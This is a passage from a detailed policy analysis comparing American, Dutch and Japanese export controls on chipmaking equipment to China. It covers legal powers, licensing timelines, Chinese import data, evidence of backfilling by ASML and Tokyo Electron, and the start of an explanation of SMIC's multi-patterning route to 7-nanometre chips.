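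The American customer rules include a new licence exception that lets suppliers ship older equipment to certain restricted fabs that do not currently make advanced chips. Suppliers must notify the bureau 45 days in advance and confirm each year how the fab is using the equipment. When the rule appeared, only one organisation qualified.

The policy gap is harder to measure because the Dutch and Japanese governments disclose so little about their licensing decisions. If they refuse nearly all applications to supply advanced Chinese-owned fabs, as American officials do, the three countries' policies differ mainly in wording.

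The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the version drafted in March, addresses each of the three gaps separately. It calls on allies to control a set of machines countrywide, to require licences for everything that goes to certain facilities, and to adopt a policy of denying those licences. The facilities include any that SMIC, Huawei or several other named companies have ever owned, even those that make only older chips. An ally could also satisfy the Act with other controls that have the same practical effect.

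The bill would also change the American list. By default, most of the lower tier, including the seven types of machine that the bureau moved there in 2024, would again need a licence for all of China, this time with a policy of denial. American companies can now sell these machines freely to ordinary Chinese fabs, and they would lose those sales. Foreign-owned fabs already operating in China would be exempt.

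### One etching machine from two suppliers

Suppose that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron offer equivalent etching machines to the same Chinese memory maker. Each machine can etch holes in insulating material that are 30 nanometres wide and 1.2 micrometres deep, or 40 times as deep as they are wide. DRAM makers need such holes for the capacitors that store data. The American lower tier covers machines that etch holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Japan's list uses the same ratio but covers holes up to 100 nanometres wide. If the machines also meet the remaining technical conditions, both countries' lists cover them.

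| The Chinese fab | Lam Research, shipping from the United States | Tokyo Electron, shipping from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Makes only older DRAM and is not on the Entity List | Needs no licence under these rules | Needs a METI licence under Japan's list; METI decides case by case |
| Makes advanced DRAM and is not on the Entity List | Needs a licence under the end-use control; the bureau normally refuses | Needs the same METI licence |
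| Is on the Entity List with a footnote 5 mark | Needs a licence because of the listing; the fab's entry sets the policy | Needs the same METI licence, but no American one |

For the fab that makes older chips, Tokyo Electron faces a stricter rule than Lam. For the other two fabs, both companies need permission, and the outcome depends on licensing policy. METI could refuse Tokyo Electron, as the bureau refuses Lam, or approve the sale and let Tokyo Electron take the order.

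Tokyo Electron's machine almost certainly contains a chip made with American technology, so the foreign direct product rule would ordinarily cover its sale to the footnote 5 fab. Japan's exemption prevents that, but Tokyo Electron would need an American licence for the sale if it shipped the machine from a country outside the bureau's group of close partners.

The bureau also makes some allowance for competition. If a fab has a footnote 5 mark and a foreign machine that does not need the bureau's licence does the same job, the bureau promises to review the licence application case by case, unless the fab's own entry sets another policy. Lam could therefore cite the Japanese machine to support its own application.

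The result changes if the two companies instead offer a general-purpose etching machine that is not on Japan's list. Lam still needs a licence to sell its machine to the advanced DRAM fab, because the American end-use control covers unlisted machines, and it should expect a refusal. Tokyo Electron can ship its version from Japan without a licence unless another Japanese control applies, such as one on military use. American toolmakers' complaint about backfilling is strongest in this case, and Japan could add many more advanced machines to its list without resolving it.

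## What Dutch and Japanese export law could not do

Both governments already had the power to require export licences for any kind of chipmaking machine, and they used it in 2023 without new legislation. Their laws are much weaker than American law at controlling unlisted machines, sales to named companies, the work of engineers and goods made abroad. Removing some of these limits would take new legislation, while others depend on how the two governments choose to interpret and apply their rules.

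| American power | Netherlands | Japan | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for listed machines | Equivalent | Equivalent | Will |
| End-use control on advanced fabs | Partial: weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Partial: weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons | Mostly will, with more legal risk for the Netherlands |
| Entity List | None, apart from EU sanctions | Partial: a list of organisations linked to weapons | Law in the Netherlands, mostly will in Japan |
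| Limits on US persons | Partial: mainly weapons of mass destruction | Partial: weapons of mass destruction | Law at first, then will |
| Jurisdiction over foreign-made goods | None | None | Law |

### Published views of the legal limits

The argument that the allies' laws limit the controls they can impose predates the American rules of October 2022. In January 2022, SIA (2022), the American chip industry's trade association, wrote that no partner country could create general controls on unlisted items for reasons unrelated to weapons proliferation. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022) expected that new kinds of controls would require significant changes in law and policy, particularly in EU member states.

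Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal with the two allies would not limit what Dutch and Japanese citizens do for advanced Chinese fabs. He said it also would not create an equivalent of the Entity List or control items that help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both controlled items that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not cover. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* therefore overstates the legal limits when it claims that neither government can do this. The same article says that joining a small group of countries to control DUV scanners would need intensive work by legislators, but the Dutch trade minister put ASML's immersion scanners under licensing by ministerial order.

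A more careful analysis, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (CSIS, 2025), separates legal authority from the capacity to enforce controls and the will to use them. Allen and Goldston find that the allies lack equivalents of several American tools but have most or all of the authority they need to tighten their controls.

The report's best evidence comes from the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Allied officials said they had used existing powers to impose restrictions that they had previously thought would need new statutes. The comparison with China is imperfect, because European governments agreed unanimously on sanctions against Russia but have no such consensus on Chinese chipmakers.

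### Control lists

The EU's law on dual-use goods, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (EU Monitor, 2021), took effect on 9 September 2021. It binds every member state directly, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules. Its common list, Annex I, consists mostly of items that the Wassenaar Arrangement and three other multilateral groups have agreed to control.

The EU adds new Wassenaar items automatically, but the Dutch government warned parliament in March 2023 that Russia could block Dutch proposals at Wassenaar. Even under favourable conditions, adding an item can take up to three years, according to CSIS.

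Article 9 of the regulation offers a way around this problem by letting a member state ban exports of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 gives this power to the Dutch trade minister, who used it to issue the order of June 2023. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant confirms that the minister could have banned the exports outright instead of requiring a licence.

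The note also describes public security in broad terms. Besides the risk from advanced weapons, it mentions other significant but unspecified long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. On that reading, the minister could add many more machines to the list.

Dutch rules can also name a country. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) records a Dutch licensing requirement for brokering 37 chemicals bound for Iraq, whoever the buyer is, and another for certain goods bound for Syria. Both countries have been under international sanctions, so these rules are weak precedents for China. But they show that country-neutral drafting is a Dutch policy, not a requirement of Dutch law.

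Under Article 10, other member states can use a national list. For example, the German authorities can tell a German company that it needs a licence to export an item on the Dutch list. Bromley and Maletta, in *Developments in the European Union's dual-use and arms trade controls*, call these "transmissible controls". When the Dutch minister announced the scanner controls in March 2023, no member state had used the procedure. She doubted that many would adopt the Dutch requirement soon, since few countries have such equipment.

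The EU's first published compilation of national control lists, in October 2023, contained only Spanish and Dutch controls. The July 2026 edition also includes a Finnish list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Article 10 makes little difference to new ASML scanners, which leave from the Netherlands, but it could help another member state stop the sale of a used one.

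The EU's powers also proved more flexible than officials had suggested. CSIS reported in March 2025 that the European Commission had said the EU lacked the legal provisions for uniform export controls. Six months later, the Commission added many nationally controlled items to the common list, including the better immersion scanners. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology network, says the Commission wants to keep member states from facing foreign pressure alone.

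Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers technology in Article 25 and goods in Article 48. Japan tightened the act after American intelligence discovered in 1987 that Toshiba Machine had supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines for submarine propellers. Article 48 allows Japan to act alone if exports of an item would obstruct international peace and security, and the government cited that article for the 23 items it added to its controls in 2023.

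The obstacle to restricting listed machines was a lack of will, since both governments could legally refuse licences as consistently as the United States does. The first Dutch order took effect two months after publication, partly to respect a standard minimum period for new rules, but the government could act faster when it wanted to, and it gave only one day's notice of the 2024 amendment.

### End-use controls on advanced fabs

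The closest European equivalent of the American end-use control, which covers even an ordinary pump bound for an advanced fab, is the catch-all control in Article 4 of the dual-use regulation. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary, lists the uses for which an unlisted item needs a licence:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
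- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

The exporter must act if the government informs it of such a use or if it knows of one. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that suspect one. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, fifteen have done so in full and Belgium in part, but the Netherlands has not.

It is unclear whether the military provision applies to China. According to the text on EU Monitor, the regulation defines an arms embargo partly by its legal form, such as a decision or common position of the Council of national ministers. The European embargo on China rests instead on a declaration that heads of government made in Madrid in June 1989. GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute, notes in *China* that EU members have never agreed on the embargo's scope and interpret it for themselves.

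The Dutch government considers the embargo to be in effect and extended it to Hong Kong in 2020 (Government of the Netherlands, *Stricter arms export policy for Hong Kong*, 2020). That decision concerned military goods, so it doesn't settle whether the catch-all covers an unlisted etching machine. Even if it does, it applies only if the machine serves a military purpose, and making phone processors for a civilian company would not obviously qualify.

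The provision on weapons of mass destruction leaves more room for interpretation. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that helping China make advanced chips could count as supporting such weapons. CSIS calls this a novel judgment and argues that European governments could read their existing law the same way. The Dutch government had already accepted part of this reasoning when it wrote in its 2023 note that chips made with the listed machines could help to develop weapons of mass destruction. The corresponding passage in the 2025 amendment, also in the Staatscourant, refers only to undesirable, possibly military, end use.

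However, Article 4 concerns what the specific items being exported may be intended for, and a general statement about a type of machine is weaker evidence of that than a finding about a particular delivery. If the Dutch government stopped a shipment of ordinary pumps because of such a statement, the exporter could go to court and might win.

Finland has a broader rule. Its export control act, as published on the legal database Finlex, requires a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for a use that significantly endangers public security or Finland's national security. The same EU regulation applies to both Finland and the Netherlands, so EU law apparently allows an end-use control that does not depend on weapons or embargoes. For chipmaking, Dutch ministers have so far used their own public-security power only to list equipment. Nobody has tested whether that power would also support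 a control based on what the customer makes.

Japan has recently widened its own catch-all control. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025) lists three purposes of Japanese export control: preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing excessive stocks of conventional weapons, and carrying out international agreements. The catch-all long focused on weapons of mass destruction. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of certain unlisted goods to countries outside Japan's most trusted group have also had to check for conventional weapons risks. According to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), they need a licence if the intended use or the buyer meets the criteria for concern.

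Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation, etc* gives machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts as examples of the goods affected by the reform. METI justified the reform by citing the growing possibility that buyers would divert general-purpose products to military use. The reform changed cabinet and ministerial orders but not the act. It took about eighteen months from METI's interim report of April 2024, which had recommended reviewing the catch-all.

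The new rule still requires a connection with weapons, so Tokyo Electron would not need a licence under it to sell an unlisted etching machine to a civilian maker of advanced memory chips. But METI had already justified its control of the 23 items by their possible military use, and it could have tried to extend the same reasoning to customers. A lack of political will was therefore a larger obstacle in Japan than the law. The same was probably true in the Netherlands, although a Dutch control on advanced fabs would be more likely to fail in court.

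### The Entity List

The EU and its member states have no general export control that targets named companies, according to CSIS. To restrict a particular Chinese chipmaker, they would have to use sanctions, which require the member states' unanimous agreement, so a single government that feared Chinese retaliation could block them.

The Dutch government could still achieve part of the same result by refusing every license application to supply SMIC with a listed machine. Such a policy might never become public, since the Netherlands does not publish every type of change in export control policy, as CSIS noted in its early analysis of the January 2023 deal. The policy would not affect unlisted machines, because the law is the obstacle to blocking those sales.

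Japan does have a list of organisations, METI's End User List, which names foreign entities that might be involved in developing weapons and helps exporters apply the catch-all control. METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025) shows that in January 2025 the list still concerned only weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The version that took effect that October added organisations whose dealings exporters must check because of concerns such as conventional weapons (METI, 2025). The revised list has 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025).

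A Japanese listing is closer to a warning than an American one, which triggers a licence requirement by itself. An exporter in Japan needs a licence if there is a risk that the listed buyer will misuse the goods. CSIS found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly imposed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had.

If METI accepted the American view that China's leading chipmakers support its military, it could probably add them to the list under the current rules. It could not easily add a company merely for making advanced chips. The law limits the reasons for listing a company, but METI has considerable freedom in judging whether those reasons apply.

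### Limits on US persons

The American limits on US persons apply even to work on a wholly foreign machine. European law regulates similar work as technical assistance, which includes repair and maintenance. *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force*, a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, sets out the test in Article 8 of the dual-use regulation. A provider needs a licence to assist with an item on the common list if the government has told the provider that the item may be intended for one of the uses in the catch-all control.

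Each member state decides whether to go further for unlisted items. The Dutch Strategic Services Act of 2011 prohibits technical assistance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for missiles that can carry them. Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary and Sweden require a licence for assistance with any use covered by the catch-all control, including military use in an embargoed country, once the authorities have informed the provider. The Dutch ban is stricter than a licence requirement but covers fewer uses.

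The Dutch government therefore gained slightly more power over engineers when ASML's better immersion scanners moved to the common list in November 2025. It can now require a licence for work on a 2000i if it believes the scanner serves a military purpose, provided that the European embargo on China counts for this rule. The 1980i is not on the common list, so only the narrower Dutch ban applies to work on it. Neither rule covers routine maintenance at an advanced fab with only civilian customers.

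In April 2025, the Netherlands added the Strategic Services Act as a second legal basis for its chipmaking order. The ministry said only that this was legally cleaner, because Dutch law treats strategic goods and strategic services separately. The change probably concerns software and technology, which a company can send abroad without shipping any goods. It did not create a general limit on what Dutch engineers may do in China.

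Japanese controls on services also cover only those linked to weapons of mass destruction, according to CSIS. South Korea and Taiwan have restricted help for China's chip industry through laws outside export control. South Korea has used an act that protects industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even when the know-how has no direct link to weapons. Japan and the Netherlands could pass similar laws.

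CSIS considers the narrow European reading of "weapons of mass destruction" a political choice. That is partly fair, since the United States imposed its own limits by reinterpreting a power over similar weapons. But a ban on people's work needs a clear boundary, and the text of the Dutch act gives an engineer no reason to think that servicing a scanner is illegal. Amending the act would be better than reinterpreting it. In 2022 the law was a real obstacle. The Dutch ban still had the same narrow scope in May 2026, but by then the government's unwillingness to seek wider powers was at least as important an obstacle.

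### Goods made abroad

Neither ally has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. CSIS illustrates this weakness with a case from July 2019, when Japan began requiring individual licences to export several chemicals to South Korea, including hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the control.

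A toolmaker could in theory do the same by building its machines outside Japan or the Netherlands. But both countries control the technology for making listed machines, so the company would normally need a licence to send that technology to a new factory. A plant that already has the technology would be harder to control.

The lack of power to impose extraterritorial controls explains little of the gap with the United States, because the Dutch and Japanese governments can already control what ASML and Tokyo Electron ship from home. It matters more for production abroad and for resale between foreign buyers. China gave itself a similar power in a 2024 regulation, though its government does not need the consent of an independent parliament. CSIS recommends that the allies pass new legislation if they need it, but there is no sign of a wish to do so. The Dutch government objects to extraterritorial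 controls on principle, so it is unlikely to propose them.

### Staff and intelligence

Broader powers would also require more officials. Wolf argued in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that the allies need more resources as well as more legal authority, and CSIS judges that the United States spends considerably more than they do on administering export controls. The Dutch and Japanese authorities may be large enough for their present tasks, but a control on every item going to an advanced fab would create far more work than the 20 or so applications a year that the Dutch government expected under its first order.

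The US Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for licensing and enforcement has stayed about the same after inflation. Alan Estevez, who then led the bureau, said in March 2024 that its data tools were inadequate and that its staff relied on systems from 2006 and 2008. The bureau depends heavily on companies to check their own customers, and an allied government with fewer resources would have to do the same.

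The bureau has also become a weaker negotiating partner. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bureau has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut contacts with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements. It may have fewer people available to help allies that want to design new controls.

A lack of intelligence is another possible limit, because officials applying an end-use control have to know what a Chinese fab makes. The Netherlands has at times relied on American information. In 2019 the Trump administration reportedly used classified reports to persuade Dutch leaders to restrict EUV scanners. But by October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry had reached its own conclusion, writing in a memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

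A lack of information therefore poorly explains Dutch caution after 2020. According to CSIS, former American officials say the reason is that allied governments do not see how the China-specific controls serve their own security or that of the allies as a whole. That would explain why these governments have used their powers over individual machines but have not sought the wider powers that the United States uses against whole fabs and companies.

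## What China bought before the controls took effect

China bought far more chipmaking equipment while the Dutch and Japanese controls were pending than it had before. Its imports of Dutch lithography machines doubled in 2023 and reached about $1.1 billion in December, the last month ASML could ship its best immersion scanners under licence. But China also bought more of the machines that neither the Netherlands nor Japan planned to restrict, and its purchases mostly stayed high until the end of 2025, so fear of the controls explains only part of the increase.

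### How long the allies took

| American measure | Later event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first equipment rules | 23 July 2023: Japan's 23 items | 289 days |
| 7 October 2022: first equipment rules | 1 September 2023: Dutch licensing of the NXT:2000i and later | 329 days |
| 7 October 2022: first equipment rules | 1 January 2024: practical end of deliveries of those models to China | 451 days |
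| 17 November 2023: American licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i for advanced fabs | 7 September 2024: Dutch licensing of both models | 295 days |
| 6 September 2024: updated American list | 8 September 2024: Japan's revised list | 2 days |
| 2 December 2024: more equipment types | 1 April 2025: Dutch amendment | 120 days |
| 2 December 2024: more equipment types | 28 May 2025: Japanese amendment | 177 days |

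The delays became shorter and almost disappeared in September 2024, but they compare only the dates of the rules. The first American list did not include immersion scanners, so the Dutch were not 329 days behind an American ban on those machines. During the 295-day interval, the American rule already covered sales of the 1970i and 1980i to advanced logic fabs.

Chinese buyers also had plenty of warning. The Dutch government announced its plans almost six months before its order took effect, and Japan published its draft rule almost four months ahead.

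### Lithography imports in 2023

In January 2023, ASML expected its sales to China to stay at about €2.2 billion for the year, or 14 percent of its revenue. China passed that amount by the end of July, having imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, 64.8 percent more than in the same period of 2022 (Shen 2023, *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*).

The increase then accelerated. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) reports that China imported $8.75 billion of chipmaking equipment of all kinds in the third quarter, and that its lithography imports nearly quadrupled from a year earlier. Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* reports that China imported 16 Dutch machines worth $762.7 million in November. TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024)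 covers the following January and February, and its growth rates can be used to calculate imports for several earlier months.

| Month | Lithography imports from the Netherlands | Machines | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | about $66 million (calculated) | – | – |
| January 2023 | about $107 million (calculated) | – | – |
| February 2023 | about $189 million (calculated) | – | – |
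| November 2023 | $763 million | 16 | $48 million |
| December 2023 | about $1,130 million (calculated) | – | – |
| January 2024 | $666 million | 20 | $33 million |
| February 2024 | $390 million | 12 | $33 million |

The 1,050 percent rise in imports in November 2023 looks so large because imports a year earlier were worth only as much as one or two immersion scanners. The dollar value of imports is a better guide, and it was still very high in November and December.

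The average price also fell by almost a third between November and January, as one would expect if Chinese fabs received the expensive 2050i and 2100i until the licence expired and only cheaper models afterwards. The samples are small, though, and the mix of immersion and dry scanners may have changed for other reasons.

Chinese customs recorded $27.4 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in 2023, 46 percent more than in 2022, according to Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment grew about twice as fast as the total.

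### Company sales through 2026

ASML's accounts show that the boom continued after the deadline. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's sales of new machines in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025 (Euronews, 2026). The quarterly figures come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025), the Taipei Times (2025), Caixin Global's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) and, for early 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

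| Quarter | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 47% |
| January–March 2025 | 24% (including services) |
| April–June 2025 | 27% |
| July–September 2025 | 42% |
| October–December 2025 | 36% |
| January–March 2026 | 19% |

China's share of sales rose from 27 to 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when the Dutch government had no pending restrictions on scanners. A single high quarter is therefore weak evidence of a rush to beat a deadline. Each scanner costs tens of millions of euros, so the timing of a few dozen deliveries can change the share considerably.

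ASML (2025) warned in October that Chinese demand would be significantly lower in 2026 than in 2024 or 2025. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales. In April it forecast total sales of €36 billion to €40 billion, which would put sales to China at €7.2 billion to €8 billion, down from €9.52 billion in 2025. The fall may be smaller, because in July ASML (2026) raised its forecast for total sales and kept the 20 percent estimate.

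China's share fell partly because sales grew elsewhere. South Korean chipmakers, which were expanding production of memory for AI, bought 45 percent of ASML's new machines in the first quarter of 2026. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still called Chinese demand strong and expected new fab construction to support it in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

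Tokyo Electron's revenue from China was about $5.8 billion in its 2024 financial year. This figure comes from dividing the company's sales to restricted Chinese customers by those customers' share of its Chinese revenue, both of which the Select Committee published. The financial year ended in March, so Japan's controls were in force for about eight of its twelve months.

### The Select Committee's investigation

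*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, found that China bought $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024 from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of the five companies' combined revenue rose from about 25 to 39 percent. The committee spent 11 months collecting sales data from the companies, which together hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market.

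The investigation did not examine whether any sale was illegal, and the committee explicitly makes no such claim. Its criticism is of the rules.

The figures cover the companies' financial years, which end in different months, so "2024" includes some sales from 2023. The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates so that currency movements would not distort the growth figures. It counted sales to facilities based in China, so the total probably includes fabs that Korean and Taiwanese companies own there. The committee keeps most of the underlying data confidential, so outsiders can check little of it.

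The three American toolmakers made about half of these sales. Tokyo Electron accounts for about $5.8 billion of the $38 billion, and ASML accounts for about $11.6 billion if one applies the committee's 36 percent share to ASML's 2024 revenue of €28.3 billion. That leaves about $20 billion for the American companies. Even perfectly matching Dutch and Japanese rules would not have affected those American sales.

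The committee also obtained figures for the number of lithography machines that ASML sold to China, as a share of its worldwide sales:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

About 247 of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. The committee found that Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of the export restrictions, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese chipmakers thus replaced the restricted models with the next best one.

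### Evidence of backfilling

The committee's main evidence concerns sales to "restricted" customers, meaning companies on the Entity List or on one of two other American lists, which cover investment and links to the Chinese military. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted at the time, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together sold $786 million.

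American sales to these customers fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, which implies a drop of about $1 billion, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales more than tripled, rising by at least $2.8 billion. Even if the two companies had picked up all the sales the Americans lost, that would explain only about a third of their increase.

Backfilling may have been even smaller than that. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, its main business, so most of its sales did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron is the main remaining candidate, but some of what it sold was equipment for coating and developing resist, which its American rivals don't make. Its sales to restricted customers grew in dollars between 2023 and 2024 but fell from 24.6 to 21.3 percent of its Chinese revenue.

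The tripling also exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the American lists grew to cover more companies. The United States added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022. If Tokyo Electron had sold YMTC the same amount every month, the committee's method would have counted none of those sales for the 2022 financial year, less than a third for 2023 and all of them for 2024. The decline in American sales is more impressive because it happened while the lists were growing.

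However, one of the report's notes contradicts that decline. According to the note, American sales to companies restricted at the time of sale grew by 16 percent over two years, while sales to companies restricted by February 2025 fell. The note may have the two definitions reversed, since Lam's sales to the second group rose sharply. The committee has not published the data that would settle the question.

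Because the list of restricted Chinese companies kept growing, this comparison uses only those that the United States had restricted by February 2025. The American toolmakers Lam and KLA together earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue in 2024 from these companies. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the figure was 19 percent. The American and foreign sales differed in timing, since most of the American sales went to companies that Washington had not yet listed.

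The clearest case is Lam, whose sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to companies that the United States only later restricted rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion (calculated from the committee's percentages). The committee suspects that the second group took over the first group's work. If so, an American company lawfully supplied much of the replacement equipment.

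American suppliers could also sell to some listed companies under licence. The committee reviewed 262 applications from two toolmakers to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 149 and refused 27, and most of the others were pending or returned without a decision. The approved machines were very likely not advanced. Still, a Japanese sale to SMIC is backfilling only if an American company could not have obtained a licence for an equivalent machine.

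Tokyo Electron likely took some of the sales that Lam and Applied Materials lost to American controls, because it competes directly with both and does not face the same rules on which customers it can supply. Its sales to restricted customers in 2024, $1.23 billion, are close to an upper limit on the sales it gained this way, and the true amount is probably well below that. The committee also noticed that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted customers fell slightly in early 2025, though the data cover only a few months.

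### Stockpiling, growth and late deliveries

Many observers saw the imports of late 2023 as stockpiling. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said Beijing was buying ASML's machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". The timing supports this view, especially the high imports in December and the lower average price in January.

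ASML's delivery times suggest a different explanation. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a technology analyst at a Berlin think tank, estimated that customers waited about 18 months for an ASML machine in 2023. TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023) reports that scanners that arrived in the last quarter would therefore have been ordered in the second or third quarter of 2022, mostly before the American rules existed. The wait for chipmaking equipment in general was only six months to a year, so buyers could have ordered etching or deposition machines after October 2022 and still received them in 2023.

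Toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their investment in 2023, which let them ship delayed Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. The committee's totals support this. Between 2022 and 2024, the five companies' total revenue grew by only about 6 percent while their revenue from China grew by 66 percent, so their sales to the rest of the world must have fallen by about $9 billion.

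ASML gave a similar account in October 2025, saying it had "underserved" China before 2022 and built up a large backlog, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025). This account also explains why ASML's January 2023 forecast was so wrong. Because the wait was 18 months, ASML already knew about most of the Chinese orders when it made the forecast, but not how many other customers would give up their places in the queue.

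The backlog may still have included stockpiling, because Chinese chipmakers had reasons to order early well before October 2022. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV scanners in 2019, and SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020. A company that expects further restrictions may place a precautionary order two years ahead.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, rejected the idea of stockpiling on the grounds that the machines were in factories, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. That rules out machines kept in storage, but fabs could still have installed more than they needed at the time, which would protect them from later controls just as well.

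The remaining explanation is ordinary growth in the production of older types of chip. The committee itself says that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips has risen. But this growth is harder to call ordinary because state-owned companies provided 69 percent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and they may build fabs for political reasons even when demand is weak.

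Sales of dry machines help separate these explanations, because the Dutch order never covered them. Between 2022 and 2023, China's share of ASML's dry machines rose by 16 percentage points, and its share of immersion scanners rose by 19. If fear of the Dutch order had driven most of the increase, the gap should have been much wider. The gap did widen in 2024, when China's share rose by 12 points for dry machines and 25 for immersion scanners. That year, Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled and the Dutch government put that model under licensing.

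This comparison suggests that growth and delayed deliveries explain most of the increase in 2023, and that stockpiling mattered more for immersion scanners in 2024. The comparison would understate stockpiling if buyers also feared controls on dry machines. Each machine's order date would be a much better test. ASML and Tokyo Electron have those dates, but neither Chinese customs nor the committee has published them.

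### What earlier action could have stopped

The Dutch government could have refused all Chinese applications for the 2000i and later models from 1 September 2023, instead of allowing deliveries until the end of the year. Customs figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would have reduced deliveries in November and December. The estimate assumes that the average price of $33 million in early 2024 reflects a normal mix of machines without those models, and that each of those models cost $60 million to $80 million. On those assumptions, five to nine of the 16 machines that arrived in November were 2000i or later models, worth $400 million to $520 million in total. If their share was the same in December, refusals would have stopped $1 billion to $1.3 billion of deliveries over the two months.

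A ban from October 2022 would have stopped more, but the amount can't be determined because the figures for earlier months do not separate the models. China imported about $4.5 billion of Dutch lithography machines of all types in the nine months of 2023 for which figures are available. Much of that was for dry machines and older immersion scanners.

Leaving the 1980i off the first Dutch list probably mattered more than the delay. China took 70 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, after Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i had ended. If the Dutch government had listed the 1980i in 2023 and refused licence applications, it could have stopped most of those sales. That would also have kept the machine from fabs that make 28-nanometre chips, not just from those that might use it to make 7-nanometre chips.

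An earlier start would have made less difference in Japan. Tokyo Electron's Chinese business remained large after July 2023, which suggests that most of what it sold there was either not on Japan's list or received a licence. If the same list had taken effect 289 days sooner, it would have stopped only sales of the advanced machines for which METI was prepared to refuse licences.

If the Netherlands and Japan had blocked every sale to companies that the United States had already restricted, they would have stopped up to $4.2 billion of sales in 2024, or 11 percent of what China bought from the five toolmakers. Lam's experience suggests that companies not yet on any list would have made some of those purchases instead. To prevent that, the governments would have had to identify those companies sooner. Companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 provided 45 percent of the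 Chinese revenue of ASML, Tokyo Electron, Lam and KLA between 2022 and 2024, but the United States had not yet listed many of them when they bought the machines.

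## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips and Huawei's AI processors

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV by building the finest patterns in several steps on immersion scanners. It was selling such chips by July 2022, before the American equipment controls, and now uses a third generation of the process to make chips for Huawei. Huawei's AI processors have depended less on these scanners, because many of those sold up to 2025 contained silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

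### How a fab prints lines finer than its scanner's limit

Chip engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The finest pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is therefore twice its resolution. An immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nanometres can print a pitch of 76 nanometres, though fabs usually allow a little more. The finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need a pitch of about 40 nanometres or less.

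A fab can halve the pitch with a technique known as self-aligned double patterning:

1. A scanner prints lines in a sacrificial material at a pitch of 76 to 80 nanometres.
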